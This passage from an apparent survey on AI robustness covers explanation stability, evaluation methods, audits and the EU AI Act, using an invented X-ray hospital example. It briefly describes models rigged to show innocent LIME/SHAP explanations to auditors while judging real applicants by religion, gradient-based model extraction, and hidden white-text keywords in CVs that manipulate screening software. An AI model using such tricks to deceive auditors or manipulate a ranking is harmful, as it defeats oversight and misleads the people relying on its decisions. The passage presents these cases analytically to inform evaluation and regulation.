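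Adversarial training can make these explanations more useful. For an ordinary image classifier, the nearest input with a different answer often looks identical to the original, so showing it explains nothing. Tsipras and colleagues made large changes to images by following the gradients of adversarially trained networks, and the results often looked like members of another class. Such an image can show a person some of the features the network associates with that class. However, the changes were much larger than those used in training, so the images don't show what a small attack would look like.

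### Why explanations of similar inputs differ

An explanation can itself be the robustness target. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, measure its stability by making small changes to an input x and keeping the resulting neighbours that get the same prediction. Their score is the average similarity between the explanation e(x) and the explanations of these neighbours:

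$$\hat{R}(x) = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{\tilde{x} \in N} r_s\big(e(x),e(\tilde{x})\big)$$

N is the set of neighbours, and r_s is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two explanations rank the features. Suppose one explanation of a loan decision ranks income first, then history, age and collateral. If a neighbour's explanation swaps income and history, the correlation is 0.8. If it reverses the whole order, the correlation is −1. The researchers say their score lies between 0 and 1, but it can be negative if neighbours get nearly opposite rankings.

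Ghorbani and others had earlier shown how unstable explanations can become under attack. They searched for small changes to an input that kept the prediction the same but changed the explanation as much as possible, and with images the difference was often easy to see. Vascotto and colleagues instead studied changes that resemble ordinary variation in the data. They tested eight tabular datasets, combining the results of three explanation methods, and counted a score below 0.8 as not robust.

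The share of explanations that failed was 15.3% for the best dataset, 29.5% for census data on adults, 66% for data on white wine and 98.8% for data on mushrooms. The networks classified every mushroom correctly, so a model can have perfect accuracy and still get unstable explanations. The researchers say that the 0.8 threshold was too strict for some datasets and that a threshold chosen for each one would often be lower. That may be reasonable, but they would choose it by looking at the scores, which makes the test easier to pass.

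The scores also depend on the method. When the researchers averaged the three explanations instead of combining their rankings, the share that failed fell from 66% to 32.5% for the wine data but rose from 27.7% to 39% for a bank's marketing data. Neighbours that resembled real data gave higher scores than neighbours made with random noise. A claim that an explanation is stable therefore needs a modifier, a domain and a tolerance, like any other claim of robustness.

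An unstable explanation might be a sign that a prediction is unreliable. To test this, Vascotto and colleagues trained three networks of similar accuracy on each dataset and recorded where they disagreed. On credit data, the networks disagreed on 43.6% of the cases with unstable explanations and 17.8% of the others. On data about beans, the rates were almost the same (4.4% and 4.7%). Instability may therefore be a useful warning in some applications, but it needs to be tested in each one.

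#### When an explanation should change

High stability isn't always good. Suppose a lender looks only at income for applicants under 25, and only at repayment history for everyone else. It approves two applicants who are identical except that one is 24 and the other is 25. A faithful explanation gives income as the reason for the 24-year-old and repayment history for the 25-year-old. A method that gave income as the reason for everyone would be perfectly stable but wrong about every applicant 25 or older.

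The same thing happens in networks that are linear only within small regions. When an input crosses from one region to another, the gradient can change abruptly even if the prediction doesn't. A method that hid the change would make the model look simpler than it is.

We can often find out whether a difference between explanations comes from the model or the explanation method. For the two applicants, we can remove each applicant's income and see whether the decision changes. It changes only for the 24-year-old, so the difference between their explanations comes from the model. Some instability comes entirely from the method. LIME, a popular method, trains a surrogate model on random inputs near the case it is explaining, so a second run on the same case can give a different explanation even though the model hasn't changed.

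Combining explanations from several methods can hide disagreement between them. In an example from Vascotto and colleagues, two methods assign a feature an importance of v and a third assigns it −2v. The average is zero, so the feature looks irrelevant even though it is important according to all three methods. When they combine explanations, Vascotto and colleagues try to avoid this by using rankings and tracking disagreements about sign.

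### The security cost of explanations

Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. Vascotto and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers built models that hid a biased classifier behind innocent-looking explanations from LIME and SHAP, another popular method. This works because both methods test the model on artificial inputs. A dishonest lender could build a model that detects artificial applicants and judges them by income, while judging real applicants by religion. The explanation would then cite income, which is accurate only for the artificial applicants.

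Other researchers have shown that two models can give the same answers on the available data and still have different gradient-based explanations. A company that controls the model can therefore deceive an auditor who relies on those explanations. An auditor who instead changes the religion on real applications and checks the decisions would be harder to fool, though the company might try to recognise those applications too.

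An accurate explanation creates a different risk because it reveals information about the model. Suppose an attacker wants to copy a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs. He needs 10,000 well-chosen queries to work out the weights if each query returns only the score, but just one if it also returns the gradient. The gradient of a deep network reveals only its behaviour near one input, but that is what an attacker needs to choose his next step.

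Counterfactual explanations also leak information, since each one shows the attacker an input on the other side of the decision boundary. Keeping explanations secret only slows an attacker, who can still approximate the model from ordinary queries. A bank could give its auditor the gradients and give each applicant only a short explanation of her own case. This reduces the leak, but it also gives the applicant less evidence to challenge the decision.

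## What each meaning of robustness requires of evaluation

Suppose a hospital buys a system that looks for a lung disease in X-rays. (The hospital and its figures are invented.) In the developer's tests, the system detected 90% of cases. At the hospital it detects 86%, which is within the contract's tolerance of 5 percentage points. However, both percentages count only the images that the system can read. It rejects 20% of the hospital's images as unreadable, and nobody else reads them. The share of all cases that the hospital finds is therefore

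$$0.80 \times 0.86 = 0.688$$

or 68.8%. The system rejects 10% of images from group A, which makes up two thirds of the patients, and 40% of images from group B. We assume that the disease is equally common in both groups, that it is as common among patients with unreadable images as among the rest, and that the system detects 86% of cases on readable images from either group. For 1,500 patients with the disease, this gives:

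| Group | Patients with the disease | With readable images | Cases found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 900 | 774 | 77.4% |
| B | 500 | 300 | 258 | 51.6% |
| Both | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,032 | 68.8% |

Group B makes up a third of these patients but more than half of those the hospital misses (242 of 468). Even a perfect model would find only 80% of all cases, because nobody reads the images of 300 of the 468 missed patients. If a radiologist read the rejected images as accurately as the system reads the others, the hospital would find 86% of cases in each group.

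The system passes under the stable-performance conception because its detection rate on readable images fell by only 4 points. Under the in-use conception, the target is the share of all cases that the hospital finds, so the arrangement fails if that target is, say, 80%. Under the social well-being conception, the hospital also has to consider the harm to each group, and nearly half of the sick patients in group B go home without a diagnosis. The arrangement fails under this conception too if group B did better before the system arrived.

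Each verdict needs its own evidence. The table gives one reasonable way to divide the work.

| Conception | Target | Who tests | When | Evidence | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable performance | Detection rate on readable images | The developer or an outside laboratory | Before release and after each change to the model | Test scores under normal and altered conditions; proofs where possible | That patients get a diagnosis |
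| In use | Share of all cases that the hospital finds | Hospital staff, the developer and an outside reviewer | Before and during a pilot, then for as long as the system is in use | Field trials, monitoring, incident logs and staffing records | That the arrangement will survive a change of staff, or that it does no harm outside its purpose |
| Social well-being | Health of each group of patients | An independent assessor, with the people affected | Before the system arrives and for years afterwards | Impact assessment, measures by group and comparison with other hospitals | That the system caused the good results, or that nobody outside the count came to harm |

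### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides the design of a stable-performance test into two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". These correspond to Freiesleben and Grote's target and modifier, but the paper focuses more on how to get from a definition to a particular test.

The answer to "of what" is a performance measure that suits the system's purpose. If a child-safety filter selects harmless videos, precision matters most, because leaving out some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shop detecting shoplifters may prefer recall, the share of shoplifters it catches, and accept false alarms. The X-ray contract specifies only recall, so a system could satisfy it by flagging every patient. A better contract would also limit false alarms.

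For "to what", Tamponi and colleagues identify three "contextual drivers" that determine which changes to test: the use case, the data and the model.

The use case covers the field, the task and the place where people will use the system. A system that reads CT scans may have to cope with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses. Resistance to attackers is vital for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus.

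How testers change the inputs depends on the type of data. They can blur an image or add noise or fog to it, and in text they can alter characters, words or whole sentences. The quality of the data matters too, because if the test uses only weak attacks, adversarial training on poor data can make a model look more robust than it is.

A model's design can also create weaknesses. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, often improves accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable to attack. A team that adds it therefore has reason to rerun the attack tests, even if the hospital and its images haven't changed.

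#### Two medical classifiers

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of systems that use convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image model, to detect disease in medical images.

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue on slides | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Test data | University of Aachen | Held-out images from Shenzhen, and a US collection |
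| Change tested | Six kinds of attack, each at three strengths | A different population |
| Measures | AUROC before and after; share of successful attacks | AUROC before and after |

AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The kidney researchers also tried two defensive training methods and measured how often attacks succeeded on 450 selected pieces of the slides.

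Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in assumptions lead to very different evaluations, even for similar systems. The studies show that researchers tested the two systems differently, but not that each system needed only the test it got. A visa applicant who must prove he doesn't have tuberculosis has a motive to tamper with an X-ray, so the second system may need attack tests as well.

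The tuberculosis test changed both the patient population and what the labels meant. The Chinese images were of confirmed tuberculosis, while the US collection recorded features associated with tuberculosis and included other lung abnormalities. Either change could explain a drop in AUROC.

Another limitation of AUROC is that it depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on the threshold for calling an image positive. If a new scanner lowered every score by 0.2, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a system with a fixed threshold would miss more patients. Hospitals buying a complete system should therefore test it at the threshold they will use.

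#### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

Tamponi and colleagues take three families of test methods from ISO/IEC's 2021 overview. In statistical methods, testers compare performance on altered data with performance on an unaltered reference set, and accept a limited drop. The X-ray contract uses a test of this kind, and its result depends on the sample size. Suppose the system's true detection rate at the new hospital is 83%, which is too low to pass. If the hospital checks 100 patients with the disease, there is still about a 25% chance that the system will detect at least 86 of them. With 1,000 patients, the chance of detecting at least 86% is less than 1%.

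Formal methods can prove mathematically, for example, that no change in brightness below a given limit will alter a decision. The proofs rely on restrictive assumptions and suit changes that people can describe exactly. They are of little use for the tuberculosis test, because nobody can write a formula for the difference between patients in Shenzhen and patients in the United States.

Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. For example, radiologists might review the system's answers on images from a new scanner. They may notice a mistake that no one had thought to test for, but their judgement has no known margin of error.

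With any of these methods, testers have to say what happens to inputs that the system refuses to process. A system that rejected 90% of images could still detect 86% of the cases in the remaining 10%. If the images it rejects are the hardest ones, rejecting more of them will raise its score.

### Field trials, monitoring and readiness

A comparison between two hospitals can hide poor performance, just as the loss gap can, so a test of the whole arrangement needs a minimum standard as well as a tolerance. If the hospital where the developer first tested the X-ray system also rejected 20% of images and left them unread, it found only 72% of all cases. The fall to 68.8% at the new hospital is then only 3.2 points.

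In a field test, evaluators watch what happens when people use a system. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot evaluation at NIST to which five organisations submitted seven applications. All seven were language models that people used through text in one of three scenarios, such as planning meals. NIST tested the models directly, had "red teams" try to provoke failures, and ran field tests in which people carried out set tasks. Assessors annotated the conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires.

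NIST's ARIA programme is meant to measure "contextual robustness", which NIST defines as a system's ability to maintain its functionality across real-world contexts and the expectations of users in them. Context includes users' goals and their social and organisational surroundings, so the definition is close to the in-use conception. But it still concerns the system's functionality, and people doing set tasks may behave differently from tired nurses on a night shift. NIST says field tests can reveal whether, how often and for whom an interaction had good or bad effects. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, however, the programme isn't designed for certification or oversight. NIST is still working out how to cover a wider range of contexts and how to report the uncertainty of its measurements.

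A field trial of the X-ray system would have to follow patients instead of images. The hospital could give a more reliable scan to a random sample of everyone it X-rays, including patients whose images the system rejected. This would be expensive, so the hospital could do it for a few weeks and then rely on monitoring.

The hospital may take months to learn that it missed a case, but it can know its rejection rate the same day. If it breaks that rate down by group, the 40% figure for group B will stand out within the first week. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding in advance what to monitor, how often to check it and what change should prompt a new assessment. It also recommends that someone check automatic alerts before treating them as evidence that robustness has declined.

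Evaluators can also learn from incidents if the hospital keeps adequate logs. Suppose a patient's disease goes unnoticed, and the log records that the system rejected her image. The model made no wrong diagnosis, so reviewers who count only its errors will record nothing. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reproducing a failure and checking whether it came from the model, other software, a service or the people involved. Reviewers who did this would ask who was supposed to read the rejected image and find that nobody had been assigned to read it.

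#### Checking that a safeguard works

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides checks into controls, which are procedures, documents and safeguards, and tests, which observe how a system behaves. The two are meant to complement each other, but all seven of the paper's checks on human oversight are controls, as is its check that a person can take over when a system fails.

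The hospital could probably satisfy that last check by stating in its manual that a radiologist reads rejected images, even if none works at night. To test the safeguard, evaluators could feed 20 blurred images into the system on an ordinary night and count how many someone has read by morning.

#### Is the institution ready?

Some obstacles are visible before a trial begins. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large public school system, one of which estimates young children's body measurements from photographs as a first step in deciding which children to refer for help. The team collected data and developed an early model within two months, but needed more than six months to extend data collection to other schools because each school required approval and coordination.

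The second project analyses children's speech and reading aloud for signs that they may have trouble learning. Before allowing wider use, internal reviewers required limits on who could see the risk scores, protection against stigmatising labels and a formal way to refer children to qualified staff. When Legara and colleagues wrote, neither project had moved beyond a limited pilot, mainly for institutional reasons.

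These projects yielded five conditions. The institution needs a workable approval process and routine for using the system, access to suitable data, qualified people to review the outputs, money to continue after the pilot, and a legal basis for what it plans to do. A team of technical leads, compliance experts, frontline staff and an external reviewer assesses these conditions before a pilot and again at each later stage. The result may be to stop, to run only a pilot, or to go ahead.

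At the hypothetical hospital, checking the condition about qualified reviewers would have exposed the problem before the first patient arrived. But Legara and colleagues don't claim to have validated their checks, and the projects that the five conditions came from can't also be used to prove that those conditions predict failure. A single assessment isn't enough either, because an institution that is ready in March can lose its only night radiologist in April.

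### Assessing social impact

Official checks on social well-being can leave out the effects on people. Buscemi and colleagues list three checks under societal and environmental well-being: whether the system tracks its energy use, whether its design respects fundamental rights, and whether there is an independent ethics committee or officer. Only the first is a test. The hospital could pass all three without anyone counting the untreated patients. Measures by group and the involvement of affected communities are also on the list, but they appear under fairness.

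An impact assessment starts from the people affected. A basic version has four steps:

1. List the people whom the system may affect, including those who never use it.
2. Name the possible harms and measure how common they are before the system arrives.
3. Decide how large a loss is acceptable for each group, and who has the authority to accept it.
4. Measure again afterwards, and compare the result with an estimate of what would have happened without the system.

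When measuring performance by group, the assessor has to choose whom to count. If she counts only images the X-ray system could read, the detection rate is 86% in both groups. If she counts all patients with the disease, there is a gap of 25.8 percentage points between the groups, and a supplier could truthfully report either result.

The people affected by a system may know where to look for its failures. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that an audit that relies only on technical developers may miss harms that others recognise, and they would give more say to people who are more exposed to a failure. Patients in group B, for example, might mention that their ward uses an old portable X-ray machine. But consultation can also miss failures, because a patient who never heard back after her X-ray may assume she is healthy and see no reason to complain.

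#### Attributing a change to one system

Suppose the hospital's radiologists found 60% of cases in each group before the system arrived. The hospital now finds 17.4 percentage points more in group A and 8.4 fewer in group B. Overall it finds 8.8 points more, so an assessor who looked only at the total would report a benefit and miss the harm to group B.

This comparison assumes that the hospital would still find 60% of cases without the system. If several radiologists were about to retire and the rate would have dropped to 50%, even group B is 1.6 points better off with the system. The same system with the same results would therefore fail a rule that limits harm to each group if the baseline is 60%, but pass it if the baseline is 50%. The gap between the groups would remain either way, so a hospital that objects to the gap itself needs a separate limit on it.

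A health service can estimate the system's effect with a random comparison, as suggested for the video service. It could introduce the system at 50 hospitals in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting. With only two hospitals, one retirement could distort the result. Even with 50, the comparison can't separate the system's effect from the effect of anything always introduced with it, such as new booking software. The comparison also ends once every hospital has the system.

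Slow effects are especially hard to attribute. Suppose word spreads in group B that the hospital misses people's illnesses, and some stop going. The hospital's detection rate stays the same because it doesn't include people who stay away. An assessor would have to survey the neighbourhood to discover the harm, then separate the system's effect from every other reason people avoid hospitals.

### The audit file

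Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness audit as a structured assessment of whether the evidence supports a particular claim, within a defined scope and against stated criteria. The claim specifies what a named system will keep doing and under which conditions. The scope sets which parts the auditors examine, and the criteria set what result is good enough. The evidence can include test results, monitoring records, logs and documents.

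*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) follows a similar order. Assessors analyse the risks and set objectives, choose criteria, review the measures taken and then reach an overall judgement.

The X-ray system could have either of these files:

| | File on the model | File on the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Detection on readable images stays close to the 90% measured in testing | The hospital finds most cases in every group of patients |
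| Scope | The model | X-ray machines, software and staff, including whoever handles rejected images |
| Criterion | At least 85% | At least 80% in each group |
| Evidence | Confirmed diagnoses for a sample of readable images | Confirmed diagnoses for a sample of all patients, rejection logs by group and staff rotas |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Both files could be accurate, and both could be titled "robustness audit".

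Auditors also need the right kind of access. With black-box access, they can query the system and see its answers. White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access adds documents and other information about how the system was developed and is used. An auditor with full access to the model's parameters could still miss the problem at the invented hospital, because the fault is in the staff rota.

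Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for such audits from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable. The practitioners' feedback led to a 44th requirement, that auditors identify components supplied by other organisations and say how limited access to them weakens the conclusion. For example, if the developer can update the X-ray model remotely, the hospital's file covers only the version the auditors examined.

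These ratings are modest evidence, because roughly four in five respondents had three years' experience or less in assessing robustness, and some had none. The requirements seemed sensible to them, but nobody has yet tried the set in real audits. The least popular requirement, at 72% approval, was to decide how much to involve each group of people partly by how exposed they are to failures. The most popular, at 88%, was that audit tools work with an organisation's existing technology. If auditors follow the same priorities, they will be better prepared to examine the model than to find out what happens to group B.

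#### What an explanation can add

The hospital's logs show that the system rejects four in ten images from group B, but they don't show why. Suppose an explanation method highlights low contrast as the reason, and the logs show that most low-contrast images come from the portable machine on one ward. The explanation saves time by suggesting what to test, and the hospital can X-ray the same test object with both machines. If the system rejects only the portable machine's image, the hospital has good evidence of the cause and can adjust or replace the machine.

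Owotogbe and colleagues also give explanations a supporting role. They recommend that auditors use explanations only where they help answer the audit's question, and that auditors state what the method can and cannot show. They warn against treating an explanation as proof of what caused a failure, because explanations can be unstable or misleading. A useful audit file would therefore record the explanation, the method and its settings, and the result of the follow-up test.

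## What each meaning of robustness requires of law and standards

The supplier of the X-ray system in the last section could choose which audit file to compile, but a legislator who makes robustness compulsory has to decide which file the supplier must compile and who is responsible for what it leaves out. The EU's AI Act makes these decisions for high-risk systems, which include some regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses, such as recruitment. Its article on robustness mostly follows the stable-performance conception. Other articles cover most of the wider concerns, often under other names and with someone other than the supplier responsible.

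### How EU law narrowed the term

The expert group's 2019 guidelines described robustness as both technical and social, and included resistance to attacks in the technical part. The European Commission's February 2020 White Paper on regulating AI kept only the technical part. Under "robustness and accuracy", it proposed that high-risk systems should be accurate or at least state their accuracy correctly, give reproducible results, cope with errors, and resist both open attacks and subtler manipulation of their data or algorithms.

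The Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act moved attacks to a separate paragraph on cybersecurity, but its recital on technical robustness still mentioned malicious actions. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties.) In the final Act of 2024, the corresponding Recital 75 covers only harmful behaviour that results from limitations in the system or its environment, such as "errors, faults, inconsistencies, unexpected situations".

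Recital 27 of the same Act keeps the older meaning. It repeats the expert group's seven principles, under which technical robustness includes coping with problems, resisting attempts to alter a system for unlawful use, and minimising unintended harm. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed a separate article applying similar principles to all AI systems. The negotiators instead put the principles in a recital and called them non-binding.

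The hiring model that copies its recruiters' prejudices falls short of Recital 27 because it does unintended harm. It may not fall short of Recital 75, under which someone would have to argue that copying bad decisions faithfully is a "limitation" of the system. A court would probably give Recital 75 more weight, because its wording is closer to that of the binding article.

Legislators have since kept to the narrow meaning. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amends the AI Act, lists poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attacks, and lack of transparency as separate risks.

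### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The binding rules are in Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces in full:

1. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.
2. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.
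3. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it.
4. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, in particular those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Backups and fail-safe plans are among the possible solutions. Systems that continue to learn must also guard against feedback loops.
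5. Systems must resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address poisoned training data or components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, paragraphs 4 and 5 name modifiers, but no paragraph sets a tolerance. Article 9, on risk management, helps a little. It requires providers, the companies that develop systems and put them on the market, to test against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. This is stricter than the ISO draft, which lets an organisation set its threshold after a baseline evaluation. But the provider still chooses the threshold, so the X-ray supplier could pick 85% or 75% and argue it is appropriate.

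"As resilient as possible" seems to require more than "appropriate". Following it literally could make a system worse. The X-ray supplier could avoid nearly all mistakes on poor images by rejecting every slightly dark image, but more patients would then go home without a diagnosis. Paragraph 4 therefore makes sense only when read with the requirement of appropriate accuracy in paragraph 1.

The meaning of accuracy also affects what has to stay stable. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) reports that the Commission uses the word to mean a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed", not the statistical measure of that name. If the X-ray system's task is to find disease in the images a hospital sends it, each rejected image counts as a failure, and the relevant figure is 68.8% of cases instead of 86%. If its task is to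 assess readable images, the provider can report 86%. The provider defines the system's intended purpose, so it has a good deal of influence over which figure counts.

### Faults and attacks

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraph 4 as a rule about unintended faults and paragraph 5 as a rule about deliberate attacks. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both, so an engineer who makes a model robust to adversarial examples is working on what the Act calls cybersecurity.

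Nolte and colleagues also find a conflict between the AI Act and the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity as protection against cyber threats, which include any event that could disrupt an information system, whether or not anyone intended it. If a power surge corrupts the hospital's X-ray images, the surge is a cyber threat under the Cybersecurity Act but a fault, and therefore a matter of robustness, under the AI Act.

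Whether a problem is labelled robustness or cybersecurity can affect what a company has to prove. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, and the Omnibus copies one of its rules into the AI Act. If a high-risk system meets that rule's conditions, authorities must treat it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The rule does not cover robustness. A company that sells recruitment software could therefore use its security paperwork to answer questions about attackers, but not about how the software handles badly scanned CVs.

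Some manipulation fits neither paragraph 4 nor paragraph 5 well. Suppose a job applicant hides keywords in her CV in white text, which the software reads but the recruiter can't see. Paragraph 4 is a poor fit because her CV contains no error or fault in the ordinary sense. Paragraph 5 covers "unauthorised third parties", but the employer invited her to send a CV. The sensible reading is that nobody authorised her to manipulate the ranking, but a provider could dispute this, and a standard could settle it in a sentence.

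### Systems, models and consistent performance

Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15 applies to systems, whereas most research on robustness tests models. This matters for the X-ray system because the step that rejects images may not be part of the model. A provider who has tested only the model has not shown that the system complies. The hospital's staff rota is outside even the broader system, because the Act treats the hospital as a deployer, an organisation that uses a system under its own authority.

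The Act doesn't define "consistent" performance either, as Nolte and colleagues note. Suppose one X-ray system detects 85% of cases every month, while another alternates between 90% and 80%. Both average 85% over a year. They are equally consistent if only the yearly average counts, but only the first passes if every month must be within 3 points of that average. A provider also has to decide whether to check for consistency only over time, or also between hospitals and between groups of patients.

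The words "throughout their lifecycle" suggest that a system should withstand distribution shift, since patients and scanners change over the years. But the Act never mentions distribution shift. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) looks for the risks behind the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and finds that distribution shift is not explicitly among them.

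By contrast, the rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, apply to the model itself. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", to evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues observe that Article 55 has no matching requirement for robustness. A language model that does worse when users reword their questions, as many did in the benchmarks described earlier, doesn't breach Article 55 unless its failures amount to a systemic risk. If a company builds such a model into recruitment software, Article 15 applies to the software, and the company has to deal with a weakness it may be unable to fix.

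### What is social in Article 15

Article 15 comes closer to the in-use conception because it refers to interaction with people. The lighting in the Thai clinics was an inconsistency in the environment that arose from how people work, so a provider under Article 15 would have to respond to it, possibly with an organisational measure such as teaching nurses to darken the room. But the duty concerns the system's resilience, and a provider could fulfil it without finding out whether more patients got treatment.

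The rule on feedback loops is also partly social, because such loops often work through a system's effects on people. It requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence later inputs. The wording matters for the loan forecast that helped cause the defaults it predicted. Once retraining has made that forecast exactly right, an auditor who takes "biased" to mean "systematically wrong" would find no bias in it.

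It is also unclear whether a model that a bank retrains once a year "continues to learn". In its guide to robustness, AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, includes both systems that learn automatically and those whose developers collect data and update them in planned steps. This broad reading is more useful because the loan forecast ends up the same whether a program or an employee starts the retraining.

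### Where the Act puts the wider concerns

Article 9 requires providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This covers much of the harm that a robustness test would miss, including harm from foreseeable misuse. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving deployers adequate information. The X-ray supplier can warn hospitals that someone has to read the rejected images, but it cannot hire a night radiologist to do so.

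Schnitzer and colleagues divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 duties, which four raters then classified. By their count, 27 duties directly address a risk specific to AI, 40 require a process and 20 require documents. The figure of 27 is approximate, because the raters agreed least about which duties address AI-specific risks, and they had similar backgrounds in AI and worked at the same institution. The result for Article 9 is clearer, with all 18 of its duties requiring a process. The article requires a provider to look for risks but leaves it to the provider to work out what they are.

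Deployers also have duties under Article 26, which requires them to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and support. The hospital would have trouble showing that it met the oversight duty if nobody was reading the rejected images.

Article 27 comes closest to requiring an assessment of social impact. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to describe who could be affected, what harm could follow and what they would do about it. However, Article 27 covers only the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. An X-ray system is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so even a public hospital would not have to assess it under Article 27.

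The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, and Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess that risk. This duty doesn't cover the video service that makes its users lonelier, because its recommender is neither a general-purpose model nor on the list of high-risk uses. If the service is large enough, it falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess several risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The Omnibus makes the risk assessments and audits under that law the first point of entry for checking AI systems built into such platforms. EU law therefore imposes a duty about well-being that covers some recommenders, but it isn't a duty of robustness.

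### Explanation as a separate duty

The word "explanation" doesn't appear in Article 15. Three other articles deal with the subject, and each has its own purpose.

Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their outputs and use them appropriately. It also requires the instructions for use to cover robustness, including any known circumstances that could affect it, which fills a gap in Article 15(3). To meet this second requirement, the provider has to tell deployers what its tests found, which it could do even for a completely opaque model.

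Article 14, on human oversight, is the closest the Act comes to treating explainability as a support for robustness. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stop it. They must also remain aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for over-reliance. Understanding the system is meant to help them catch failures while it is in use. Article 14 does not imply that a model will perform more stably because someone can explain it.

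Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems in a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. This right doesn't depend on whether the system is robust. It applies only to uses listed in Annex III, so a patient whose disease the X-ray system missed could not use it.

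Schnitzer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a list of 40 risks. They link outputs that lack interpretability to Articles 13 and 14, and a lack of robustness to Article 15. They also write that the Act doesn't explicitly address the explainability of models. This is consistent with their list because interpreting an output is different from explaining how the model produced it. A doctor, for example, may be able to interpret an output such as "87% risk" correctly without knowing how the model arrived at it.

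The Spanish guide makes a more direct connection by including "relevance" among the properties associated with robustness. AESIA defines relevance as how strongly each input affects the output. Testers assess it to confirm that a system's accuracy depends on the correct factors, either by having a person check or by comparing the results with validated references. The pneumonia model that relied on hooks should fail this check. But feature attribution did not reliably reveal planted faults that nobody suspected, so a supplier could pass the check in good faith with a model that depends on the wrong factors.

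### Standards that are still missing

EU product laws usually state goals and leave the details to harmonised standards. These are voluntary, but a company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, the X-ray supplier has to convince the authorities that its own interpretation of "appropriate" is correct.

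CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request for standards in May 2023. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the deadline was April 2025, and by late that year the organisations expected to finish in early 2026. They did not finish in time for August 2026, when the rules were originally due to apply. The Omnibus, which came into force in July 2026, gives the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. Article 15 will now apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

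The Act also exempts older systems. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of an X-ray system model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.) The exemption is odd for robustness because it favors systems that stay the same while their surroundings change, which are the ones distribution shift harms.

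#### ISO/IEC 24029 and prEN 18229-2

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers only neural networks. Part 1, published in 2021, is an overview, Part 2 describes formal methods, and Part 3, a draft, covers statistical methods. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote in November 2025, only Part 1 had become a European document. It is a technical report, although they call it a harmonised standard at one point. It gives no presumption of conformity, because that requires a standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal for this purpose.

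The draft European standard meant to do this for Article 15 is prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to select, measure and validate metrics, and what to document. They doubt it will specify acceptable error rates, because standards bodies usually avoid such value judgements and experts don't agree on the numbers. If so, the X-ray supplier will learn from the standard how to justify a threshold, but not whether 85% is enough. It is also unclear whether anyone is developing the benchmarks that Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage.

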